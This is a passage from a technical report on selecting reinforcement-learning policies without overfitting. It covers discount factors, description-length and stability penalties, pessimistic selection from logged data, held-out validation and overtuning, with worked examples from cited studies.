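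They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the largest discount factor earned the most reward. With moderate noise, a smaller one could do better, and with heavy noise the agents failed at every discount factor. The agents learned by acting in a simulator, not from a fixed set of records, so this experiment does not show that the smaller discount factor helped by preventing overfitting to a small sample.

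Policies under partial observability can also be restricted by limiting how much of the past they use. *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability* (François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues, 2017) proves that a smaller representation of the history lowers the risk of overfitting but may leave a loss that more data cannot remove. The two-armed bandit shows both effects. A policy for ten plays can depend on 349,525 possible histories, but one that uses only the last two plays needs instructions for just 21 cases (1 + 4 + 16). This restriction also excludes UCB1, which needs the totals for each arm.

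*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) extended the analysis to learning from an expert's demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm is given the transitions but not the rewards. It searches for rewards that would make the expert's actions optimal, then uses them to choose actions in states the expert never visited. Xu and colleagues prove that the set of policies the algorithm can produce again grows with the discount, and they give a similar bound with one term for short-sightedness and one for limited data.

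They tested two algorithms on four gridworld tasks, with a true discount of 0.99, and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. A discount below 0.99 was best for every combination of task, algorithm and amount of data. But the best discount did not always rise with the amount of data, although the bound predicts that it should. For the algorithm based on linear programming, it first fell sharply and then rose gradually.

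Xu and colleagues attribute the initial fall to the need to extrapolate. With very few demonstrations, most states have none, and a long horizon lets the algorithm infer what to do in those states from the ones the expert visited. This benefit outweighs the extra overfitting. With somewhat more data, extrapolation matters less and a shorter horizon does better. The strongest restriction is therefore not always best for the smallest samples.

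Horizon length can matter for reasons unrelated to the number of policies. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained policies to reach goals by imitating recorded behaviour, treating later states in the same recording as the goals. Training on more distant goals made the policies worse at reaching nearby ones, even when a perfect planner supplied a series of easy intermediate goals. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a loss of information, since many routes lead to a distant state and reaching it is therefore weak evidence of which action the agent took first.

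### Restrictions that remove good policies

A smaller discount helps only if the planner can still choose a policy that is good for the true task. In the random problems, where every action earns some reward and its effects fade quickly, a horizon of two or three steps was enough. When only reaching a distant goal earns a reward, a short horizon can lead to a very poor policy. With a discount of zero, every action that doesn't reach the goal immediately looks equally good. With any discount below 1, as Zhou and colleagues note, the advantage of the right action shrinks exponentially with the distance to the goal. If the goal is 50 steps away and worth 1, wasting one step reduces the discounted return by 0.006 with a discount of 0.99 and by 0.0005 with a discount of 0.9.

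Using a smaller discount factor also restricts the plan most for the actions with the most data, where there is least reason to. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that planning with a smaller discount factor acts like a prior on the transitions that is stronger for actions with more data. This is because it has the same effect as replacing a fixed share of every estimated transition with a standard one. If the share is 10%, this is equivalent to adding one imaginary observation for an action with 9 real ones, and 100 for an action with 900. An ordinary prior would add the same number of imaginary observations to both, so it would have much less influence on the action with more data.

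The boundary between restricting policies and penalising their scores is not sharp, as the discount factor shows. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, for some learning algorithms, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty to the training objective. According to *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a lower discount factor also gives the same values as planning pessimistically over a set of possible models.

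The strength of any such restriction has to be chosen, and the best setting depends on the data. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, a discount of 0.99 did badly with few trajectories, as did 0.3 with many. Choosing the discount on held-out data did nearly as well as the best fixed discount at every sample size, even though a model estimated from a small held-out set gives a biased estimate of a policy's value.

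## Penalising complexity or uncertainty

A restriction rules out a policy however well it scores. A penalty keeps every candidate but requires a better score from those more likely to have been lucky. The search then returns the policy with the lowest

mean training regret + penalty

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such a preference a soft bias and argues that it makes hard restrictions unnecessary. In one example, Wilson fits polynomials to data from three functions of different complexity. A 15th-order polynomial with a heavier penalty on its higher-order terms did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, for all three functions and every amount of data tested.

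### Charging for description length

The finite-class bound divides the permitted probability of failure, δ, equally among M policies. The shares don't have to be equal. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses a weighted version of the argument, which works as follows for regret between 0 and T:

1. Before seeing any scores, give each policy π a weight P(π), so that all the weights add up to at most 1.
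2. Allow π a failure probability of δ × P(π).
3. By Hoeffding's inequality, the expected regret of π exceeds its mean training regret by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2Nε²/T²). Set this equal to δ × P(π) and solve for ε.
4. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so the union bound covers all the policies at once.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected regret of every policy is therefore at most

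mean training regret + T × √((ln(1/P(π)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2N))

The second term, ln(1/P(π)), can serve as the penalty. One way to penalise length is to write each policy π as a string of L bits and give it the weight P(π) = 2⁻ᴸ. The penalty is then L × ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. By Kraft's inequality, the weights add up to at most 1 if no policy's string is the beginning of another's.

The formulas in the bandit search used 20 different symbols, so five bits per symbol are enough. If each operation is written before the quantities it applies to, a reader can tell where a formula ends, so Kraft's condition holds. The formula r + 1/n has four symbols (addition, r, inverse and n) and takes 20 bits. The best formula for 1,000 plays, r + 3/(n + 2), has seven symbols and takes 35 bits. The table gives their penalties for 100 plays, 100 training problems and 95% confidence. The last column uses the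 earlier assumption of normal errors, with a standard error of 0.2, instead of Hoeffding's inequality.

| Formula | Bits | Penalty from Hoeffding's inequality | Penalty with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| r + 1/n | 20 | 29.0 | 1.16 |
| r + 3/(n + 2) | 35 | 36.9 | 1.48 |
| Margin the longer formula needs | | 7.9 | 0.32 |

With normal errors, if the short formula has a training regret of 2.00, the longer one must have a regret below 1.68 to be chosen. With 10,000 training problems the margin would be only 0.03, so the preference for short formulas weakens as the number of training problems grows. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality is far too strict. With that margin, no seven-symbol formula could replace a four-symbol one with a regret of 2, because regret cannot fall below zero.

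### Why length is an imperfect measure

Many formulas encode the same policy, but the code gives them different lengths. For example, r takes 5 bits, √r takes 10 and r × 2 takes 15, so a search that happens to find the policy in a longer form penalises it too much. Wilson's version of the bound uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Nobody can compute this in general, so in practice we have to use the length of some known program, or the size of a compressed file, instead.

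Duplicate formulas also waste weight. Equal weights for the 99,020 distinct policies would correspond to 16.6 bits each, so the five-bit code improves the guarantee only for formulas of up to three symbols. Adding up the weights of all the formulas that encode a policy would help. For a policy with 240 equally long formulas, about the average number in that search, this would reduce the effective code length by nearly eight bits.

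A policy's length also depends on the language used to write it. UCB1 takes seven symbols with C = 1 and nine with C = 2, although both versions are equally likely to fit a sample by chance. Any weights fixed in advance give a valid bound, as Wilson notes, but badly chosen weights make the bound loose.

Penalising a policy with numerical weights also requires choosing how precisely to write them. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for neural networks. With normal errors, as in the table, the penalty for the 16 weights of POWER-1 is 5.4 at 32 bits per weight and 2.7 at 8 bits, though rounding to 8 bits might make the policy worse. For the 81 weights of POWER-2, the penalty would be 6.0 even at 8 bits. This penalty would have ruled out POWER-2, although it did slightly better than POWER-1 on new problems.

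Yang and colleagues measure a network's complexity without choosing a code for its weights. They train the network on successive blocks of data and count the bits needed to encode each block's labels using the network trained on the earlier blocks. The complexity is the total number of bits minus the number needed with the final network. In their experiments, which used image classifiers rather than policies, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalisation error on two standard image datasets.

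Recent searches with language models have produced long programs that generalise well. In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026), language models wrote programs that estimate how far to trust a prediction. The programs from Anthropic's Claude models were much more complex than the others, with 10 to 30 input features, but generalised better. The paper conjectures that the models' prior knowledge is part of the reason. This would fit the weighted bound, where length matters only as a substitute for prior plausibility. A long program that an expert would probably write may deserve more weight than a short, strange one. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of complexity, because the Claude models may have written programs that were better in other ways.

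### Smoothing the policy

A memorising policy depends too much on individual training problems. Deleting one from the sample would greatly increase the policy's regret on that problem.

A selection method is algorithmically stable if deleting any one training problem changes the selected policy's loss on any problem by at most a small amount β. Tamar and colleagues use a theorem that Bousquet and Elisseeff proved in 2002. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of a stable method's choice is at most

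training loss + 2β + (4Nβ + B) × √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

where B is the largest possible loss. The number of candidates does not appear. The guarantee is useful if β shrinks faster than 1/√N.

To obtain stability, Tamar and colleagues add a penalty to the cost of every step:

λ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the policy's probabilities of taking each action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the L2 norm of the probabilities. It equals 1 if the policy is certain to take one action and about 0.71 if it takes each of two actions with probability 0.5.

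The penalty matters most when two actions are nearly tied. If λ is 0.1 and one action is 0.05 worse than the other at the last step, the penalised policy takes the worse action 31% of the time. If the difference is 0.1 or more, it never does. In a near tie, deleting one problem could switch an unpenalised policy completely from one action to the other, but it changes the penalised policy's probabilities only a little.

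Standard proofs of stability require a convex objective, which means that blending two solutions never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. The expected cost of a policy is not convex in its action probabilities, because the probability of a sequence of actions is a product of the probabilities at each step. Tamar and colleagues show that a weaker property, quadratic growth, is enough. It means that the penalised cost rises by at least λd² at a distance d from its minimum. They derive it from a result about how fast an optimisation method called mirror descent converges on penalised policies. In its simplest form, the rest of the argument is:

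1. Let π be the winner on all N problems, π′ the winner after one problem has gone, and d the distance between them.
2. By quadratic growth, the penalised cost of π′ on all N problems is at least λd² higher than that of π.
3. On the remaining problems, π′ is at least as good as π. The whole difference must therefore come from the deleted problem, which has a weight of 1/N. If the loss on one problem changes by at most k × d, the difference is at most kd/N.
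4. So d is at most k/(λN), and the loss on any problem changes by at most k²/(λN).

Policies need one more assumption, because the deleted problem may lead to histories that are rare on the others. Tamar and colleagues assume that, under any policy, no history is more than D times as likely on one problem as on another. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the penalised choice compared with the best policy of all is then at most

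2λT + 2κ/(λN) + (4κ/λ + 3cT) × √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

where κ = 2D²c²T²|A|, |A| is the number of actions and c is the largest cost of one step. The result also assumes finitely many states, actions and costs, independently drawn training problems, and a search that finds the exact minimum.

The term 2λT is the bias from the penalty, which keeps the policy from committing to one action even when the data clearly support it. A smaller λ reduces this bias but increases the other terms, so λ should shrink as the number of training problems grows, but not too fast.

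### When stability improves on counting policies

The bound for the set of all deterministic policies grows exponentially with the horizon, because the number of histories does. The stability bound replaces the number of histories with D². D does not depend on the number of actions, so the stability bound has an advantage when there are many actions. If problems differ only in states that the policy can visit at most k times in total, D also stays fixed as the horizon grows, so the stability bound is better than the counting bound for long enough horizons.

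If the problems differ at every step, D can grow exponentially. For two-armed bandits with success probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, one result can be three times as likely on one bandit as on another, so D can reach 3⁹ by the last of ten plays. The stability bound then requires more than 10²⁷ training problems to guarantee a regret within 1 of the best policy's, whereas a bound based on counting the distinct policies requires about 143,000. If success probabilities can be anywhere between 0 and 1, D is infinite and the stability bound gives no guarantee.

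Tamar and colleagues prove another bound that does not involve D, for a distribution over finitely many problems. It depends on the probability of the rarest problem. For four equally likely two-armed problems and ten plays, this bound requires about 520 million training problems for the same guarantee. Rimon and colleagues estimate each problem's probability from its frequency in the sample, then find the best policy for those estimates. Their bound requires about 6,300 training problems.

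For continuous distributions, Rimon and colleagues smooth the problem distribution instead of the policy, as described earlier. They conclude that penalising the policy seems preferable when the horizon is short and any result possible on one problem is possible on all, while smoothing the distribution is better when the horizon is long and a few numbers describe each problem. They also extend their bound to problems described by many numbers that vary mostly along a few directions.

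A 2022 experiment tested the idea on a task in which an agent has to find a goal somewhere on a semicircle. It added imaginary problems drawn from the smoothed distribution to the training of VariBAD, an algorithm that trains a neural network to infer which problem it is facing. With 20 or 30 training problems, this modestly increased the average reward on 50 new problems. With 10, both versions generalised badly, and with 40 the original was already nearly optimal. Regularisation therefore helped only when the sample was large enough to show the shape of the distribution but too small to cover it.

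### Subtracting a multiple of the standard error

A policy's score may deserve distrust because of properties of the policy, such as its length or lack of smoothness, or because the score rests on little evidence. Lack of evidence matters most with logged data, which record an earlier policy's actions and their results. A candidate that resembles the earlier policy has many relevant records, while one that acts very differently may have almost none.

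*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) distinguishes greedy selection, which takes the highest estimated value, from pessimistic selection, which first subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. A common form of pessimistic selection chooses the candidate with the highest

estimated value − k × standard error

*Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to public spending, where a programme's value is its benefit to recipients per dollar of net government spending. A programme of comprehensive support services had the highest estimate among those for adults over 25, at 1.39, but its standard error was 1.11. Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme, had an estimate of 1.16 for single adults, with a standard error of 0.04. With k = 3.2, the penalised values are about −2.2 and 1.0, so the rule selects Medicaid. Any k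 above about 0.22 gives the same choice.

The rule can also favour a mixture of programmes over a single one. Among programmes for younger people, Head Start, a preschool programme, had an estimate of 1.84 and a standard error of 0.47. Dividing the budget about equally between it and a college grant lowered the estimate to 1.64, but also lowered the standard error to 0.30 because the errors in the two estimates were independent, so the penalised value rose from 0.48 to 0.76.

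Chernozhukov and colleagues choose k so that, with 95% probability, every candidate's true value is at least as high as its penalised estimate. For 1,000 candidates with independent normal errors, k is about 3.9. Because this bound holds for all candidates at once, it also holds for the selected one, whose penalised estimate needs no further correction for the winner's curse.

The same choice of k limits the loss from selecting the wrong policy. The selected policy's true value is at least its penalised estimate, which is at least the best policy's penalised estimate. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its penalised estimate. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out, this limit depends only on uncertainty about the best policy, so poor data on the other candidates does not weaken it. Greedy selection has no such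 limit, because a single very uncertain candidate can win by luck.

### Uncertainty penalties in a simulator

Standard errors can also differ when all candidates run on the same simulated problems. Suppose one policy loses 20 units on a tenth of the problems and nothing on the rest, while another loses about 2.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The first has the lower mean regret, 2.0, but its standard deviation is 6. With 100 training problems, adding two standard errors gives 3.2 for the first policy and 2.3 for the second. With enough problems, the standard errors become negligible and the first policy is selected, whereas worst-case selection would still penalise it for the loss of 20.

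Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, analyse penalties based on the variance of the losses in the sample. In some cases, the excess loss from choosing wrongly shrinks like 1/N, compared with 1/√N for selection by the mean alone. The underlying inequality, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states it for losses between 0 and 1, limits the error with probability at least 1 − δ to

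√(2v × ln(2/δ) / N) + 7 × ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1))

where v is the sample variance. For one policy with a regret between 0 and 100 and a standard deviation of 2, this gives 9.2 with 100 problems, only slightly better than the 12.2 from Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 problems it gives 0.14 instead of 1.22. The second term, which does not depend on the variance, dominates in small samples.

### When pessimism selects a worse policy

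Pessimism makes it less likely that an overestimated policy is selected, but more likely that a good policy with an uncertain estimate is passed over. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules for choosing a single bandit arm from existing records. The optimistic rule adds the uncertainty term instead of subtracting it. With a suitable adjustment, all three rules have the best possible worst-case guarantee, up to logarithmic factors.

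Pessimism and optimism can perform very differently on the same bandit. Pessimism works well if the records contain many plays of at least one good arm, and optimism does if they contain many plays of all the bad arms, since the neglected arms must then be good. Xiao and colleagues built 100-armed bandits on which each approach beat the other. They also prove that any method that does as well as possible on one bandit must do arbitrarily worse than the best method on some other.

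The argument for pessimism is that the records it needs are easier to obtain. If a random subset of k arms has unlimited records and the rest have one play each, the upper bound on regret is lower for pessimism than for optimism with probability at least 1 − 1/k, or 99% when k = 100. The actual regret may not be lower.

Pessimism did harm in *Depth or Description?* (2026), which compares selection rules for policies that decide which information to acquire next. On data from the intended source, greedy selection already found the best policy in 107 of 108 settings. Pessimism lost 0.25 in value with the smaller of two samples and 0.10 with the other, which was eight times as large. All the reported lower bounds were correct, but the penalty grew with the size of a policy's decision tree and so favoured policies that were too simple.

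The outcome can also depend on which candidates are available. Sayah Varg and colleagues examined this by adding a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour to the candidates. However, their pessimistic scores were heuristic and not guaranteed to be lower bounds.

### Choosing a model from logged data

The standard error itself comes from a model, and a wrong model can be confidently wrong. Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization*, ask whether the data can also show which model to use. In their setting, each record contains a situation (such as a patient's condition), one action and the reward for that action. A linear model predicts the reward from d features, and a pessimistic rule chooses the action. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret compared with any other policy is at most

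approximation error + √(d/n) × coverage

where n is the number of records. The approximation error comes from features that cannot represent the true rewards. The factor √(d/n) reflects the complexity of the model. The coverage factor is large if the other policy's actions are rare in the records.

In supervised learning, a selection method can do nearly as well as if it had known which model would best balance approximation error and complexity. Lee and colleagues prove that this is impossible when coverage matters too. For any factor, however large, there are sets of models and records for which every selection method's expected regret exceeds the best single-model guarantee by that factor. This happens even when each model contains the previous one. Their proof uses a bandit whose arms were played very unequal numbers of times.

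Selection becomes possible if one of the three sources of error can be ignored. When every model can represent the true rewards, it is enough to compute a pessimistic value for each action under each model and choose the action with the highest value. This method can use different models in different situations, but if the models cannot represent the true rewards, their approximation errors can add up.

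Lee and colleagues can balance the other two errors when the worst possible coverage is acceptable. One method compares intervals around the models' estimates, and another picks the model with the smallest prediction error on held-out records. The guarantee for held-out selection includes an error that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of held-out records, so halving it takes 16 times as many records. In their small simulations, both methods eventually came close to the best model, and held-out selection did better with less data. If complexity doesn't matter, one can just use the largest model.

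### Copying the logged actions

Large neural networks often generalise well in supervised learning, even when they are flexible enough to fit random labels. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) found in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* that this holds for only one of two ways of learning from logged actions.

A value-based method trains a model to predict rewards and then takes the action with the highest prediction. A policy-based method directly trains a policy to maximise its estimated value by inverse probability weighting:

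(1/n) × the sum of rᵢ × π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / pᵢ

Here aᵢ is the action recorded in situation xᵢ, rᵢ is its reward, pᵢ is the earlier policy's probability of taking it, and π(aᵢ|xᵢ) is the new policy's probability of taking it.

Suppose action A always pays 1, action B always pays 0.6, and the earlier policy chose between them by tossing a fair coin. When B was recorded in a situation, the sum has a positive term for taking B and none for taking A. A policy flexible enough to treat every situation separately therefore copies the recorded action everywhere. Its estimated value is 1.6, but it earns 0.8 on average, the same as the coin. The policy that always takes A has an estimated value of about 1.0, which is correct.

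Subtracting a multiple of the ordinary standard error would not help. With 100 records, the standard error is about 0.04 for the copying policy and 0.10 for the policy that always takes A, so the penalty would favour copying even more.

A flexible value-based method doesn't have this problem. It learns that the reward for B is 0.6 in the recorded situation and estimates the reward for A from similar situations. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call its objective action-stable, because the true rewards are the best possible prediction whichever action appears in the records. The policy-based objective is action-stable only if exactly one action has a positive weight. Subtracting 0.8 from every reward in the example would achieve this, but in general it requires a number for each situation that lies between the best action's reward and the others. Finding these numbers is usually as hard as learning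 all the rewards.

For two actions, they prove that a fully flexible policy-based method has an average regret in the recorded situations of at least

τ × average of (probability of instability × difference in expected reward)

where τ is the smallest probability with which the earlier policy took any action. In the example this is 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2, exactly the loss from copying. More random records contain better information about both actions, yet they raise this minimum. The regret of a value-based method is at most 2/√τ times the root-mean-square error of its reward predictions, so it falls as the predictions improve.

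A 2021 experiment with two actions and 100 records redrew the recorded actions 20 times while keeping the situations and potential rewards fixed. The policy-based networks changed greatly from one draw to the next, while the value-based networks hardly changed. The same study also turned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, into a bandit problem with a reward for naming the right category. Rewards of 1.1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one caused a large loss in policy-based learning. Lowering both rewards by 0.2, to 0.9 and −0.1, made the loss much smaller, although this does not change which policy is best.

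Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a lower bound on new situations only for a simple method that copies the nearest recorded situation, and could not prove one for neural networks. They also caution that policy-based learning may do better when the models are too small to represent the true rewards, or when a hidden factor influenced the recorded actions. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compares related estimators for choosing among a few fixed policies. Model-based estimates selected much better on datasets where the true values were known exactly. The advantage reversed where weighted estimates stood in for the true values, apparently because that comparison favours estimators of the same kind.

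### Equal penalties and different problems

A penalty can change the relative ranking of two candidates only if their penalties differ. All six winning formulas in the bandit search had seven symbols, so a length penalty would not have affected the choice among seven-symbol formulas. If half of the 99,020 policies had this length and independent errors, the luckiest of them would still score more than four standard errors better than its true performance. Likewise, if every candidate's score has the same standard error, pessimistic selection picks the same winner as greedy selection.

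A penalty also does not correct distribution mismatch. The best formula for 10 plays, √n × (r − 1/2), is the same length as the best for 1,000 plays, r + 3/(n + 2), so penalising length would not have prevented the first formula's poor results in the 1,000-play game. The standard error does not reveal the mismatch either, because it measures only how precisely the score estimates performance on problems like those in the sample, and it shrinks as more problems are drawn from the wrong distribution.

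*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that adding training problems may not improve generalisation unless the number of problems relevant to the target grows in proportion.

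## Choosing the winner on held-out problems

A formula that won because it happened to suit 100 training bandits has no such advantage on 100 new ones. Scoring it again on new problems can therefore expose its luck, even where a penalty would not change the choice. The usual procedure leaves the candidate set as it is and uses three sets of problems:

1. Search on the training problems, by any method.
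2. Freeze a shortlist of finalists, including all their settings.
3. Score the finalists on a second set, the validation problems, and keep the best.
4. Measure the winner once on a third set, the test problems.

The third set, the test set, is necessary because the winner's curse also inflates the best validation score. The test score does not have this bias, because only the selected policy is evaluated on the test set.

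### A guarantee that counts only the finalists

Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026), in *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, state the guarantee for a search in which language models write programs. Each program is a kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are. A statistical method called a Gaussian process uses the kernel to predict a function's value at new points. Kernels make predictions instead of choosing actions, but the selection problem is the same. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of the finalist with the best validation score exceeds that of the best finalist by at most

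L × √(2 ln(2F/δ) / V)

where F is the number of finalists, V is the number of validation problems and L is the largest possible loss. This is the finite-class bound applied to the finalists alone.

The bound does not depend on the size of the original candidate set, because it rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any policy fixed independently of the problems used to score it. Frozen finalists meet this condition for the validation problems, however many candidates the search tried and however long their code is. If the final choice reused the search problems, the guarantee would have to cover every program the language models could have written.

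One search had 10 finalists and 50 validation problems. At 95% confidence, the bound is 0.49 × L, which is too large to be useful. Using 1,000 finalists would raise it only to 0.65 × L, but reducing it to 0.1 × L with 10 finalists would take about 1,200 validation problems.

The table applies the same bound to the bandit policies from earlier sections. It shows how many problems are needed to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a regret within 1 of the best available.

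| Candidate set | Choosing from the whole set | Choosing among 10 finalists |
|---|---|---|
| 99,020 formulas, 100 plays | 304,000 | 120,000 |
| All deterministic policies, 10 plays | 143,000 | 1,200 |

The saving is modest for the formulas, because the requirement depends on the size of the set only through its logarithm. For the set of all policies, the requirement falls by a factor of about 120. However, "best available" now means the best finalist, so if the search has discarded every good policy, validation cannot recover one.

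Suwandi and colleagues also note that the guarantee covers only new problems of the same kinds as the validation problems, which must be independent draws. They add that some of their forecasting problems overlap in time and their error score has no upper limit, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to their own results.

Those results are still encouraging. In the search with ten finalists, each problem was to predict a mathematical test function from a few sampled values. The validation problems came from the same five families of functions as the training problems, and the 60 test problems came from six other families. The ten programs ranked in almost the same order on the validation and test problems, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The winner's error rose from 0.540 in validation to 0.601 in the test, but a standard kernel's error also rose by 0.061, so the new functions were probably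 just harder.

Validation was not really needed in this search, because the same program also had the highest search score among the nine programs with complete records. The choice of held-out data mattered more when Suwandi and colleagues forecast greenhouse gases. The kernel selected on new periods of the carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide records came first among 58 candidates on each of two other gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12. The kernel that did best in hindsight on a third new gas, sulphur hexafluoride, did worse than the selected kernel on every CFC period.

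### Dividing a limited number of problems

Holding out problems for validation leaves fewer for training. In an earlier example, one policy had an expected regret of 2.0 and 1,000 others had 2.5. With 100 training problems and a standard deviation of 2 across problems, the search picked the best policy about 24% of the time. The table compares three ways of improving on this, again assuming independent normal errors.

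| Second stage | Problems used | Total runs | Chance of picking the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100,100 | 24% |
| Score all policies on 100 more problems | 200 | 200,200 | 61% |
| Score the top 10 on 100 new problems | 200 | 101,100 | 45% |
| Score the top 100 on 1,000 new problems | 1,100 | 200,100 | 89% |

When a simulator can generate unlimited problems, testing a long shortlist on many new problems is a much better use of 200,000 runs than extending the first stage. When only 200 problems exist, scoring every policy on all of them is more likely to find the best policy than splitting the problems between the two stages, but it takes about twice as many runs and leaves no new problems for measuring the winner's performance.

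Experiments on hyperparameter tuning are consistent with the second case. Schneider and colleagues review a 2018 study of tuning a classifier on 118 datasets. It found that reserving a separate set of examples for the final choice made the result worse because it left less data for tuning.

### Meta-overfitting and funnel selection

Problems can also differ greatly in how much compute they need. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for optimisers, the rules that adjust a neural network's weights during training. An optimiser is a policy in this report's sense because it maps the gradients seen so far to the next change in the weights. Their evolutionary search started from AdamW, a standard optimiser, and repeatedly inserted, deleted or altered one statement of a program. Each search evaluated 20,000 to 30,000 distinct programs on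 small training tasks that took up to 20 minutes on one chip. The tasks the optimiser was meant for could be more than 10,000 times larger.

They define meta-overfitting as the search score continuing to improve while performance on larger held-out tasks gets worse. This definition is closer to Schneider and colleagues' "overtuning" than to their "meta-overfitting".

Chen and colleagues show two searches in which they also tested the best programs on a task about 500 times larger. In one search, performance on the larger task began to fall about 15% of the way through, while in the other it rose until about 90% and reached a better level. About half of 50 searches began to meta-overfit early, but many lasted much longer. The later meta-overfitting began, the better the programs did on the larger task, so a fixed early stopping point would have ended some of the best searches too soon.

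The fall may have happened because a program was lucky on the small tasks, or because it really is better on small tasks and worse on large ones. Testing on more small tasks would reduce the effect of luck but wouldn't fix this mismatch, so Chen and colleagues selected programs on progressively larger tasks, a method they call funnel selection. A program had to beat the baseline on a task 10 times larger before they tried it on one 100 times larger. If one program in ten passes each stage, testing 1,000 programs this way takes the same compute at each of the three sizes, and the whole funnel takes 3% of the compute needed to run them all on the largest task.

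They then simplified the survivors, on the intuition that simpler programs are more likely to generalise. About 70% of the statements in the evolved programs had no effect on the output, so they removed these, along with others that made little difference, such as an arcsine. The result was Lion, an optimiser that keeps a running average of the gradients and uses only the sign of each component of its update. Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to 2 percentage points over AdamW. On some large language and image-text datasets, the difference was not statistically significant.

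### Transfer to new environments

In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of discovering parts of a learning algorithm. They ran each search on a simulated walking robot or a set of small arcade games, then tested the discovered parts on other games and robots.

They also searched for the part that limits how far each update can change a policy. For this part, programs proposed by a language model did significantly worse than an evolved neural network in the training environments but best of all in the new ones. Choosing by training score would therefore have selected the wrong candidate. The language model's programs had stayed close to their starting point, the widely used algorithm PPO, so it is not surprising that they worked in many environments.

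The same thing happened in a search for an optimiser with about 20 inputs, where the language model's best proposal was almost a copy of the standard optimiser Adam. That proposal did better in new environments than a neural network that had beaten it in training. But the comparison favoured the language model, because its optimiser used a learning rate tuned separately for each environment, including the new ones. In a version of this task without memory, the language model's proposals failed badly.

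Goldie and colleagues also dispute Chen and colleagues' suggestion that symbolic programs generalise better than neural networks. They translated trained networks into formulas and found this was unlikely to improve performance. But they chose the formula that copied the network most closely, rather than a simpler one. They also did not search directly for programs, as in the search that produced Lion, because it would have taken too much compute. They ran each search only once. The 50 optimiser searches show how much the results of identical searches can differ, so some of the differences between methods may be due to chance.

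### How held-out problems wear out

The guarantee no longer applies once validation results influence which candidates the search tries next. Suppose a search submits ten finalists, learns only which one won, and uses this to prepare the next ten. Over ten rounds, the finalists could include any of about 11 billion programs, depending on which one won each round. The bound has to cover all of them, which takes about 4.5 times as many validation problems as a single round. If the search also sees the scores, many more outcomes are possible, and the validation problems become training problems.

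This can happen without any automated search. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, point out that analysts often try several ways of preparing their data, such as different methods for filling in missing values, and keep whichever predicts best. Many don't realise that this is also tuning. If they don't account for it in the evaluation, the performance they report may be inflated.

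Reusing the same held-out data does not always do much harm. Entrants in Kaggle competitions submit many models for scoring on the same public test data, but a large 2019 study, which Schneider and colleagues review, found little evidence of substantial overfitting in these competitions.

Their own analysis of hyperparameter tuning shows how often the harm is serious. Tuning withholds some examples from model fitting and uses them to score each configuration. The search returns to these examples hundreds of times, so they do the job of training problems, and only a separate test set can show how good the final choice is. For the runs in their seven collections, Schneider and colleagues calculated relative overtuning as

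(test error of the final choice − lowest test error of any front-runner) / (test error of the first configuration − lowest test error of any front-runner)

where a front-runner is a configuration that had the best validation score at some point in the search. If the first configuration has a test error of 20%, the best front-runner 15% and the final choice 17%, relative overtuning is 0.4, which means that the search lost 40% of the improvement it had found. Above 1, the final choice is worse than the first configuration tried, which may simply be the default.

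Schneider and colleagues left out the 38.5% of runs in which no front-runner improved on the first configuration by more than 0.001, because dividing by such a small improvement would be unreliable. Relative overtuning was below 0.1 in about 70% of the remaining runs and above 1 in about 10%. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had overtuning in more than half of their runs and severe overtuning in over 15%.

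### More data, early stopping and reshuffling

More accurate validation scores reduce overtuning more reliably than anything else Schneider and colleagues examined. They fitted statistical models to 14,400 runs, each trying 500 random configurations. The table gives the estimated effects of more data and of cross-validation, which splits the data several times and averages the results. Both effects are relative to using 500 examples and a single split.

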